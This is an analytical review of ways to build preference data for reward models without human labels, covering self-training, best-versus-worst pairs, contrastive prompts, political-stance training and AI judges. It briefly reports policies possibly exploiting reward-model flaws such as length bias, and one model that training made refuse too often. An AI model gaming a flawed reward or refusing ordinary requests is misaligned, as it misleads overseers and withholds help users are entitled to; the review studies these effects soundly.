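The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argued that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the result. For example, many people choose a gamble with good odds over one with a large prize, but put a higher price on the one with the large prize. Imputation assumes that the missing value exists. If a rater would form a preference only by comparing the two responses, there is no existing preference for a program to recover.

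Defenders of imputation can reply that human labels have the same fault. Tversky did not let his students express indifference, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some raters record choices where they hold no preference. The reply is fair for single labels, but the errors add up differently across many labels. Suppose raters can't choose between the formal letter and either the warm one or a clumsy copy of the warm one, so they pick at random. Their labels on the formal letter and the clumsy copy split evenly, and the fitted reward gap is 0.

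A program can infer those labels only for raters who happened to pick the formal letter over the warm one. Since everyone prefers the warm letter to its clumsy copy, the program always concludes that the formal letter beats the copy, which turns random picks into a unanimous preference. Human labels lose their advantage over inferred ones if the choices aren't random. If the wording of the question pushes most raters towards the formal letter, as Slovic's argument suggests, collecting more labels with the same wording won't help.

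Developers can let raters record ties and abstentions, but should treat the two differently in training. A tie enters the loss as half a win for each response, which pulls their rewards together. An abstention should add nothing to the loss, so that other labels determine the gap between the rewards. Abstentions can still bias the data if raters with one view skip more often, as with the blunt and diplomatic answers discussed earlier.

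Another option is to replace the single score per response with a general preference model, which takes two responses as input and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. Such a model can represent a cycle. In Nash learning from human feedback, two language models compete to write the response that the preference model favours. For the three groups in the table, the best strategy is to give each response a third of the time. But Liu and colleagues show that if one response beats every other by a majority, Nash learning settles on that response alone. In the 60–40 example it would always choose A, whereas a reward model fitted to human labels on every pair would choose B, which nobody ranks last.

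*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also avoids assuming transitivity, but has one model respond to the other instead of having both move at once. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) learns directly from comparisons without a reward model, and in some simulated tasks it matched a reward model even when some labels were randomly flipped. *Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps the Bradley-Terry model but tries to find cycles and near ties in the data and concentrates labelling there.

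None of these approaches helps if the data contain only an inferred label for A against C, because a general preference model would learn that label as readily as one from a human. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* recommends checking any ranking built from pairs by counting how many sets of three options form a cycle. SeqRank and LiRE can't provide this count for strict preferences, because they save effort by skipping the third comparison. To find cycles, developers have to have people compare some pairs whose order could have been inferred.

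## Letting a reward model label its own training pairs

Unlike completing a ranking, self-training doesn't require human comparisons that already link the two responses. A developer fits a reward model to the human labels, uses it to predict the winners of pairs that nobody judged, and trains on both the human labels and the predicted ones, called pseudo-labels. The developer is still trying to capture the original raters' preferences, and assumes that the model's confident predictions are right.

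### Confident labels for robot clips

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, applied self-training to clips of robots. Their reward model predicts which of two unjudged clips the rater would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold (0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task), the program labels that clip as preferred. It leaves out the other pairs, though they may pass the threshold later as the model changes.

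SURF also crops both clips in a pair to the same random length, starting at random points, and keeps the label. Unlike pseudo-labelling, which is imputation, cropping is augmentation, and it fails here if the cut removes the moment that decided the rater's choice, such as the robot dropping the cup.

In a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match a robot trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500. But the rater was a program that read the true reward, as in most of the ranking experiments, so these results can't show what happens when raters disagree.

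### What unjudged pairs can contribute

Pseudo-labels add no evidence about raters because they are generated only from the existing human labels. Suppose raters chose the more formal of two answers in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and the reward model has learned this rate exactly. If it labelled another 1,000 pairs by choosing the formal answer at random with probability 70%, the pooled rate would stay at about 70% and the reward gap at about 0.85. Self-training instead gives every pair the more likely label, so the formal answer wins all 1,000 new pairs. The pooled rate rises to 85%, and the gap roughly doubles to 1.73.

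Unjudged responses still provide new data about what language models write. This data can improve a reward model if some assumption connects it to what people prefer. The cluster assumption is that responses in a dense group deserve the same judgment, so the boundary between good and bad runs through regions with few responses. Suppose summaries of a post fall into two groups, those that mention the writer's question and those that omit it, and raters have judged only a few of each. The unjudged summaries show where one group ends and the other begins. Robot clips often divide this way because the window ends up either open or shut. Formality varies by degrees, so there may be no gap between formal and informal responses.

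The consistency assumption, which also underlies augmentation, is that small changes to an input don't change its label. SURF relies on it when it labels a pair of full clips and then trains on cropped versions. *DeDPO* (2026), a method for image generators, uses copies of an image with different amounts of noise, so that the model doesn't just learn to reproduce its own answer to the same input.

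Both assumptions can also spread a mistake. If the few human labels on a cluster are misleading, self-training gives the whole cluster the wrong label, and further training makes the model more confident in it.

### What a threshold does when raters are divided

A threshold of 0.99 would exclude the pairs on which raters split 70–30, if the model had learned that rate correctly. The reward for formality would then depend only on human labels. A threshold of 0.6 would include all of those pairs and double the gap. In SURF's tests on a walking task, thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 worked about equally well, and 0.95 did worse.

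A high threshold offers less protection when human labels are scarce, because the model's confidence may be wrong. Suppose raters split evenly on some kind of pair, and the dataset has five labels for it. All five will agree by chance about 6% of the time. A flexible model can then pass any threshold, because no opposing label limits the gap between the two responses' scores. It will label every unjudged pair of that kind the same way, turning an even split into a unanimous preference. If the dataset covers 200 such kinds of pair, this could happen to about 12 of them.

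Recent methods still use thresholds. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which trains a reward model to write out its reasons, discards pseudo-labels with low predicted probabilities. It describes the spread of errors over successive rounds as a major challenge.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deals with disagreement by learning a separate reward for each user. It uses a user's own comparisons to estimate how likely that user is to choose a response with a given score. It then labels single unjudged responses as good or bad for that user and skips the unclear ones, so the same response can be labeled good for one user and bad for another.

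Labelling single responses is difficult because adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how its responses are ranked. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but any cutoff between 1 and 100 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. They therefore penalise pairs whose average score is far from 0, which moves the scores in both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

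With this adjustment, adding the unjudged responses raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points for users in the training data, whereas adding them without it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. For 19 real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, PerSPL predicted 83.0% of choices correctly, compared with 81.3% for the best competing method. Each user had 25 labelled pairs.

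Centring itself assumes that every pair contains one good response and one bad one. In the earlier example, with utilities of 5 and 4 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for another, it would mark the response with utility 4 as bad and the one with utility 1 as good. The accuracy gains show that such labels can still help rank responses to the same prompt.

### The best and worst of many responses

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, looked for pairs that a reward model is especially likely to label correctly. For each prompt, a language model writes 64 responses. A "teacher" model trained on human labels picks the best and worst through a knockout tournament, and these two form a new pair. A "student" reward model then trains on equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs.

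The table gives results for Reddit summaries. The last column shows how often the summary the student scored highest out of 64 beat an ordinary summary from the same language model.

| Training pairs | Agreement with held-out human choices | Win rate of the student's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random responses, labelled by a model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
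| Plus the best response and the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs slightly reduced agreement with people, as we would expect from labels that add errors but no evidence. Pairing the best response with the worst raised agreement to 72.5%, which was also the teacher's accuracy. The teacher compares two responses directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each separately, as the student does. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the teacher's better use of the same human labels.

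The new pairs also have the advantage of containing the kind of text that the student will later score, whereas this language model would be unlikely to write most of the responses in the human data.

A smaller model trained on held-out human choices, not a person, judged the comparisons behind the win rates in the last column. It agreed with people on about 71% of other pairs. In the third row, the win rate rose although agreement with human choices fell, so one measure can't replace the other.

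### How selection favours errors

Picking the highest score also picks out responses that the teacher overrates. Suppose a response's score is its true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best response scores

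$$1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.5$$

above average. Since reward and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score. The winner's true reward is only 1.25 above average, and the other 1.25 is error. The worst response is likewise underrated by 1.25. The score gap between them averages 5.0, but the true gap is 2.5.

| Responses per prompt | Average score of the best | Part due to error | Pairs in which the winner has the higher true reward | Pairs in which the winner has the higher error |
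|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 75% | 75% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 99% | 99% |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | over 99% | over 99% |

The fourth column shows why West-of-N outperforms ordinary self-training, and the fifth shows the drawback. Suppose the teacher's error is to reward length, which raters don't value. With 16 responses, the winner is better in 99% of the synthetic pairs, but it is also longer in 99% of them. These pairs don't show which property people like, so a student trained on them alone will learn to reward length as much as the teacher does. This preference is manufactured, although people who checked the labels would find nearly all of them correct. They would have to compare equally good responses of different lengths to expose it.

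A better teacher reduces the problem. If the error's variance were a quarter of the true reward's, only a fifth of the winner's score would be error. A reward model computes its scores from the text, so the student can learn many of its mistakes. Random error unrelated to the text would do less harm, because the student could not learn to predict it.

Pace and colleagues prove that if the teacher's predicted probability is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough responses the best-against-worst label is correct with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$. An error of at most 5 percentage points would therefore guarantee at least a 90% chance of a correct label. But the error limit must hold for every pair, including the extreme ones the method selects, and a teacher's average accuracy can't establish that. The proof also assumes that each prompt has some pair of responses on which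 all raters agree. If at most 70% of raters agree on any pair, the guarantee falls from 90% to 60%.

Pace and colleagues recognised that using many responses could exploit the teacher's errors, but they saw no decline in performance with up to 64. They also found that GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels as the number of responses grew. The table predicts that more labels will be correct even as the winner's error increases, so GPT-4's agreement doesn't rule out exploitation of the teacher's errors.

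### A language model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a language model score its own responses instead of using a separate reward model. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model, on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of five, three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit comparisons without first fitting a reward model. The improved model then wrote and scored the next set of responses.

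GPT-4 preferred the second model's answers to the first's by 55.5% to 11.7%, and the third's to the second's by 47.7% to 12.5%, with the rest counted as ties. Yuan and colleagues also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that later models had a larger lead over the baseline. The models' scores agreed with human rankings of other answers on 78.7% of pairs for the first model, 80.4% for the second and 81.7% for the third.

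The models received no new human labels between rounds, so their improved agreement with human rankings must have come from another source. A language model learns a lot about good writing before it is trained to score answers, and it may use only part of that knowledge. Its judgments also depend heavily on the scoring instructions. Before it had seen any scoring examples, the model agreed with 65.1% of human rankings under one set of instructions and only 26.6% under another.

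The third model's answers were also 2.3 times as long as the first's. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to the results and that they had not established whether their models were exploiting flaws in the reward. GPT-4's judgments can't settle this because GPT-4 itself prefers longer text.

The method improved mathematics and reasoning less than other skills. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge individual steps in its reasoning.

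Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anyprefer* that a model that judges its own responses amplifies its biases, because the writer and the judge share weights. They therefore use a separate judge and give it tools. In their text experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model writes five responses, and GPT-4o ranks them using web search and an existing reward model. The best and worst responses form a pair. GPT-4o then rates the pair's quality, and if the rating is too low, the program revises the instructions to both models and tries again.

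The trained model averaged 56.9 on the text benchmarks with GPT-4o as judge and no tools or revision. Tools raised this to 59.9, and revision raised it to 61.0. In a human check of 200 examples involving images, the judge was right 89.6% of the time with tools and revision, and 67.2% without them.

An outside judge can supply knowledge that the human labels lack, and search results can correct factual mistakes. But in the text experiments, GPT-4o both ranks the responses and checks the resulting pairs, so a bias in its preferences can pass both stages. Most of the text benchmarks test whether answers are correct, so they would barely detect such a bias.

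### Whether bias grows over repeated rounds

Self-training can run for many rounds, with each model labelling data for the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a language model's prior biases, if the way it learns from examples in its prompt approximates Bayesian inference. Experiments have given mixed results.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and then trained them repeatedly on their own output. When the models simply imitated that output, the traits usually stayed level or faded. In one set of 270 runs, traits grew in only 12, and small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decline. When a trait did grow, the text often became repetitive or incoherent.

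Preference training was different. In each round, a rule labelled the newest model's responses as better than the original model's, and DPO trained on those pairs. Traits reliably grew when training continued from the latest model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. The rule favoured the trait by design, so these experiments show how fast a constant bias can build up but not whether a model's own judgments would create one. GPT-4o mini, rather than people, measured the traits.

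Training for too long between rounds can also make the labels worse. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), models labelled emphasis and emotion in speech. With 50 passes through the data between relabellings, the pseudo-labels became much less accurate, and in one case their accuracy score fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave more stable results. Although these labels were not preferences, a reward model trained on its own labels runs the same risk of fitting mistaken ones too closely.

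Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more encouraging result in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Under their assumptions, the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the reward in their analysis is the log of the probability the model gives its own response, and success means giving a high probability to its own most likely response. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B 40%, while 90% of raters prefer B. If the update strength is set so that each round squares the odds, A's probability rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. The model becomes more consistent, as the theorem predicts, by growing more confident in the answer that most raters reject.

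*ConsistRM* (2026) combines pseudo-labels from the current round with those from earlier rounds, and assigns a neutral label when they conflict. This removes labels that change between rounds, but it would not remove a stable bias, which produces the same label every time.

Human labels can stop an error from sustaining itself if there are enough of them on the right pairs. Suppose a model wrongly favours blunt answers to some kind of question, and labels the unjudged pairs accordingly. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the blunt answer, $h$ the share of labels on such pairs that come from people, and $\tau$ the confidence threshold. A new model that fits these labels exactly will predict that the blunt answer wins with probability $hp + (1-h)$. If this is below $\tau$, the pseudo-labels drop out in the next round and the human labels decide. The error therefore corrects itself when

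$$h > \frac{1-\tau}{1-p}.$$

If 30% of raters prefer the blunt answer, human labels must make up more than 14% of the total with a threshold of 0.9, and more than 1.4% with a threshold of 0.99. Without a threshold (equivalent to $\tau$ = 0.5), they must make up more than 71%. The calculation assumes that each round starts with a new model and replaces the old pseudo-labels, as PerSPL does. The human labels must also reflect raters' real choices. If the error began with five unrepresentative labels, the developer needs new ones, because reusing those five won't correct it.

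*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model was retrained over five rounds on updated comparisons of the latest responses. The bias grew rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. Response quality also improved less in the fifth round. The updated labels restrained the bias only after it had spread widely. By the fifth round nearly all the new responses were biased, so few comparisons could still favour a biased response over an unbiased one.

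Which pairs humans label therefore matters as much as how many they label. SURF sends raters the pairs on which its three reward models disagree most. This resolves uncertainty efficiently but is unlikely to reveal a mistake that all three make confidently. Developers can keep $h$ above zero for such mistakes by also sending raters a random selection of the pairs that passed the threshold. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate and reduce the bias in the pseudo-labels.

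## Writing responses to fit a chosen label

Self-training starts with two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. A developer can also start with the label and have a language model write one response that should win and another that should lose. These pairs need no rater or judge because the instructions determine the winner. The method assumes that people would prefer the response written to win and that they don't mind how else the two responses differ.

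### Contrasting prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) make two copies of a prompt and add a different phrase to each. To train for harmlessness, one copy might ask for a "harmless, helpful response" and the other for a "harmful, unhelpful response". A language model answers both, and the answer to the first copy counts as the preferred one. The first phrase should be more likely to bring out the intended quality, but the two phrases should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, so that the answers differ little in other ways.

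The experiments used LLaMA models from 2023 with 7 and 30 billion parameters. For comparison, Yang and colleagues had the same models judge two answers to an unaltered prompt. They then tested the resulting reward models on 2,000 pairs that people had judged.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with people on harmlessness | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, 7 billion parameters | 35.6% | 60.6% |
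| Contrasting prompts, 7 billion | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| AI judge, 30 billion | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| Contrasting prompts, 30 billion | 55.9% | 66.7% |

The smaller model seemed better at writing a bad answer on request than at recognising one. With the larger model, the advantage of contrasting prompts over the judge on helpfulness almost disappeared. People who compared the final language models found the same pattern. On a scale where the two scores add up to 9, contrasting prompts beat the judge on helpfulness by 5.88 to 3.12 with the smaller model, but only by 4.51 to 4.49 with the larger one.

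Many labels were still wrong. A separate reward model trained on human choices agreed with 54% of the smaller model's harmlessness labels and 68% of its helpfulness labels. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that contrasting prompts don't guarantee that the response labeled the winner is better, and its method also has the language model score each pair.

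### What the reward model learns from such pairs

A rater reads two texts and gives them a label, whereas RLCD takes a label and samples two texts to go with it. Let $p_+(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ under the positive prompt, and $p_-(y \mid x)$ the probability under the negative one. If a pair contains responses $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the one labelled as the winner are

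$$\frac{p_+(a \mid x)\,p_-(b \mid x)}{p_+(b \mid x)\,p_-(a \mid x)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model sets the log of these odds equal to $r(x,a) - r(x,b)$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the fitted reward is therefore

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

This formula gives a response a high score if it is much more typical of the positive prompt than of the negative one, for whatever reason. It doesn't include people's preferences.

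Suppose a developer wants accurate answers and uses a "helpful" and an "unhelpful" prompt. The helpful prompt also happens to produce longer answers, but raters care only about accuracy. Under each prompt, accuracy and length vary independently.

| Feature | Share under the helpful prompt | Share under the unhelpful prompt | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 40% | ln(0.8/0.4) − ln(0.2/0.6) = 1.79 |
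| Long | 90% | 30% | ln(0.9/0.3) − ln(0.1/0.7) = 3.04 |

The reward model scores a long, inaccurate answer 1.25 above a short, accurate one, and predicts that 78% of raters would choose the long one. As with West-of-N, the labels look good on inspection. When only one response in a pair is accurate, it is the labelled winner 86% of the time. The model rewards length more than accuracy because length distinguishes the two prompts more reliably, even though nobody values length.

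Tone, hedging and political stance work the same way. If 60% of the answers to the helpful prompt favour some policy and 50% of the answers to the unhelpful prompt do, the fitted gap for favouring it is 0.41. Raters who split 60–40 in favour of the policy would produce the same gap.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with politeness. When their phrases mentioned it often, the trained model quickly learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of the mentions. When the phrases mentioned only harmlessness, the model often gave harmless replies unrelated to the conversation.

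Training also changed the length of answers. After helpfulness training with the smaller model's pairs, they averaged 118 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 79 for the original model and 35 after training on the judge's labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may be more helpful on average, and people did prefer them in this case, so some of the extra length was probably welcome. The theoretical analysis in *RLCD* can't show how much, because it describes each response by a single number for the intended quality and doesn't include a second feature such as length.

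The choice of writer can become an accidental feature of preference data. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a first attempt that used refusals written by people as winners and the model's own responses as losers. The model assigned low probability to the human refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The revised recipe used refusals that the model wrote itself under a special instruction, so both responses came from the same writer.

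For some of its pairs, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) instead uses a weaker model to write the good response and a stronger model to write the bad one, for example by having it answer a slightly off-topic prompt. This makes the pairs harder and keeps fluency from revealing which response is preferred. But the rejected response in these pairs always has the stronger model's style, so the reward model could learn to score that style lower unless other data correct for this.

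### RMBoost and its weights

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a language model write the first response normally. They then pick a label and ask for a second response that is better or worse than the first in named respects, such as relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. An AI judge checks the pairs and discards those where its verdict differs from the intended label, which is about a quarter of them.

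The remaining pairs helped when combined with human labels. On a question-answering dataset, a reward model built on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, predicted 70.3% of held-out human choices after training on human labels, 64.1% after training on RMBoost pairs, and 75.0% after training on both. Mixing in RLCD pairs instead left accuracy at 70.3%. The mixtures were 30% to 50% synthetic. In a pilot test, adding seven synthetic pairs for every human one, the ratio at which LENS scored best, could make the reward model worse.

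Shen and colleagues also analyse how training on constructed pairs differs from training on human-labelled ones. Training on constructed pairs is equivalent to training on human data in which each example has a weight, equal to its probability in the constructed data divided by its probability in the human data. For RMBoost, the weight is

$$\beta = \frac{\Pr(l)}{\Pr^*(l \mid x,y_1,y_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(y_2 \mid x,y_1,l,I)}{\Pr(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

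Here $l$ is the label, $I$ is the instruction for writing the second response, and the star marks the choices of human raters. The first fraction compares how often the program picks the label with how often raters would give it to this pair. The second fraction compares the probability of the second response under the instruction with its ordinary probability. If $\beta$ is 1 for every example, the constructed data are as good as human data.

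Shen and colleagues cancel the first fraction because a developer can add a copy of each pair with the responses in swapped order, which makes both labels equally common. Swapping balances the labels across the whole dataset, but it doesn't change what raters think of any particular pair. If only 10% of raters would agree with a label, the first fraction is 0.5/0.1 = 5, with or without the swapped copies. Shen and colleagues criticise AI judges for the same problem, since a wrong label from a judge also has a very large weight. They remove the target preference from the analysis when they cancel the fraction for RMBoost.

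The second fraction is a poor measure by itself. If it were exactly 1 for every response, the model would write the same text whichever label it received, and the labels would be coin flips. For the full weight to equal 1, the model has to write ordinary responses in proportion to how often raters would give them the chosen label:

$$\Pr(y_2 \mid x,y_1,l,I) = \Pr(y_2 \mid x)\,\frac{\Pr^*(l \mid x,y_1,y_2)}{\Pr(l)}.$$

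A developer could check this only by asking raters about the pairs.

In the experiments, RMBoost's weights without the cancelled fraction varied more than RLCD's and had a median closer to 1. This suggests that RMBoost's responses are more diverse and closer to ordinary ones, but it doesn't suggest that raters would agree with the labels. The length measurements are more informative because they compare an accidental feature directly with human choices. In the question-answering data, both methods tended to produce winners longer than the losers, but RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the human-labelled pairs.

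### Changing a model's stance on contested topics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) chose political stance as the intended feature. They took prompts on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, from two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each prompt twice, once instructed to show strong support for a position and once to show strong opposition. This gave 9,453 pairs of responses. In a manual check of 100 pairs, the responses took the intended stances.

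Bhatia and colleagues then made two datasets from the same pairs, one in which the supporting response always won and one in which the opposing response always won. They used these to train Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that had already learned to follow instructions from either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks.

They compared three training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO and SimPO train on the pairs directly. DPO measures changes relative to the starting model, whereas SimPO doesn't use the starting model as a reference and mainly requires the winner to be more probable than the loser by a set margin.

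To measure stance, Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 questions, 50 per topic, and sampled five answers to each question. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported the position, opposed it or was neutral, then averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%. The table shows how much the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's stances changed after training on WildChat. A change of 0.50 means 50 percentage points.

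| Topic and algorithm | Change in support when support wins | Change in opposition when opposition wins |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |

With DPO, the same texts trained the model to support abortion or oppose it, depending only on which response the developer labeled as preferred. No rater had chosen either response. Human labels from a population split 55–45 would imply a reward gap of only 0.20 between the two stances, but these datasets set no limit on the gap because the same stance is preferred in every pair.

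DPO also nearly eliminated neutral answers about abortion. Their share fell by 0.85 or 0.86, depending on which side the labels favored. The pairs were not designed to compare neutral answers with partisan ones, so even raters who agreed with every label might have preferred the neutral answers that the model stopped giving.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances a model already has, and attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But in models that started from Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 when the preferred responses expressed opposition. PPO therefore doesn't always prevent large shifts, though the paper lists identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models in this condition, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

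Ordinary preference data had much less effect. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected responses usually take similar stances and differ more in style. Across the three topics reported for UltraFeedback, most changes were 0.20 or less, but SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. An accidental difference in stance therefore matters most when a developer generates chosen and rejected responses under different instructions, because the difference can then recur in thousands of pairs.

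### Changing one feature at a time

Constructed pairs can also correct a reward model's bias. A language model can make these pairs by rewriting a response to change one feature, but it often changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos when asked only to make a review more positive or negative. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the effect of typos as well as sentiment.

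Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time. If the original review is negative, the first rewrite makes it positive and the second makes it negative again. Comparing the two rewrites removes the effect of the typos, since neither contains them. The unwanted changes cancel out on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the intended feature. The first condition would fail if making text more negative also made it shorter.

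*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test four reward models on length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because many of those questions required specialist knowledge, and crowdworkers in the US and UK judged the rest.

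The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. But people chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 training pairs. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They attribute these imbalances to human annotators. However, the pairs come from a version of the Skywork collection, whose original description shows that another reward model assigned most of the labels. Some of the imbalance may therefore have come from synthetic labels.

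To correct the biases, they took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the loser. The original winner remained the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding some ordinary conversations for structure and jargon. The table shows the change in disagreement with the human majority, in percentage points.

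| Feature added to the loser | Change in disagreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the added feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This is good evidence that constructed pairs can bring a reward model's preferences closer to those of raters, particularly for jargon, where the human judgments came from outside the research team.

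The results for structure show how an unchecked labeling rule can contradict raters' preferences. Suppose raters prefer the original winner by 0.41 on the reward scale, or 60–40, and adding a list to the loser raises its reward by 1.0. About 64% of raters would now choose the rewritten response, but the rule still labels it the loser. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains an AI judge with a similar rule, which treats length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. That rule also needs to be checked against people's preferences.

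Besides the added feature, the training pairs also differed in the quality of the original responses, and GPT-4o had rewritten only the loser. A reward model could therefore reduce its loss partly by penalising GPT-4o's style. Even double rewriting leaves some differences. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is divided into labelled points such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one is in ordinary prose, so a reward model that favours structured text might score the vague answer higher.

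*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs meant to cancel the effect of such accidental features. Each pair consists of two answers to one question, attached to an unrelated question and labelled a tie. If the reward model has learned to favour bullet points, these pairs teach it not to reward them in an irrelevant answer, but they don't show how much people like bullet points in a relevant one.

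A developer can rewrite both versions of each response, confirm that they differ only in the chosen feature, and ask people to compare a random selection of the pairs. The labels for the remaining pairs of the same kind should then match the rate at which people chose each version. If people choose the longer version 34% of the time, it should be labeled as preferred in 34% of the remaining pairs, which gives a reward gap of about −0.7. Always labeling the longer version as worse would turn this moderate dislike into a much stronger one.

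## Replacing raters with an AI judge

A developer can ask a language model to judge which of two finished responses is better, instead of writing responses to fit a label. The judge fills in a verdict that a person could have given, and the aim is usually to match the preference of the raters it replaces. The labels are safe if the judge chooses each kind of response about as often as those raters would, which is a stronger condition than agreeing with them on most pairs.

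### From two responses to a probability

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) describes a typical judging procedure for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The prompt opens with instructions, which may be a single question or a guide as detailed as those given to human annotators. Worked examples can follow. The prompt then gives the text and the two responses, and finishes with an ending such as "Preferred Response=", so that the model's next token should be "1" or "2". The program reads the probability of each token and rescales the two to add up to 1.

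Judges often favour a response because of its position, so the program runs the judge twice on each pair, with the order reversed the second time, and averages the results. If response A gets 80% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its label is 65%. The judge can also write out its reasons before the program reads the probabilities. Writing out reasons consistently improved agreement with human choices, whereas detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

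The reward model then trains on the judge's probability itself. A label of 65% trains it toward a reward gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, between the two responses, so the judge's confidence determines how strong the learned preference is. But a judge can be 95% confident that one response is better when only 60% of raters would choose it.

### Constitutional AI, RLAIF and current practice

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the model had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The training data combined 182,831 of these harmlessness labels with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness.

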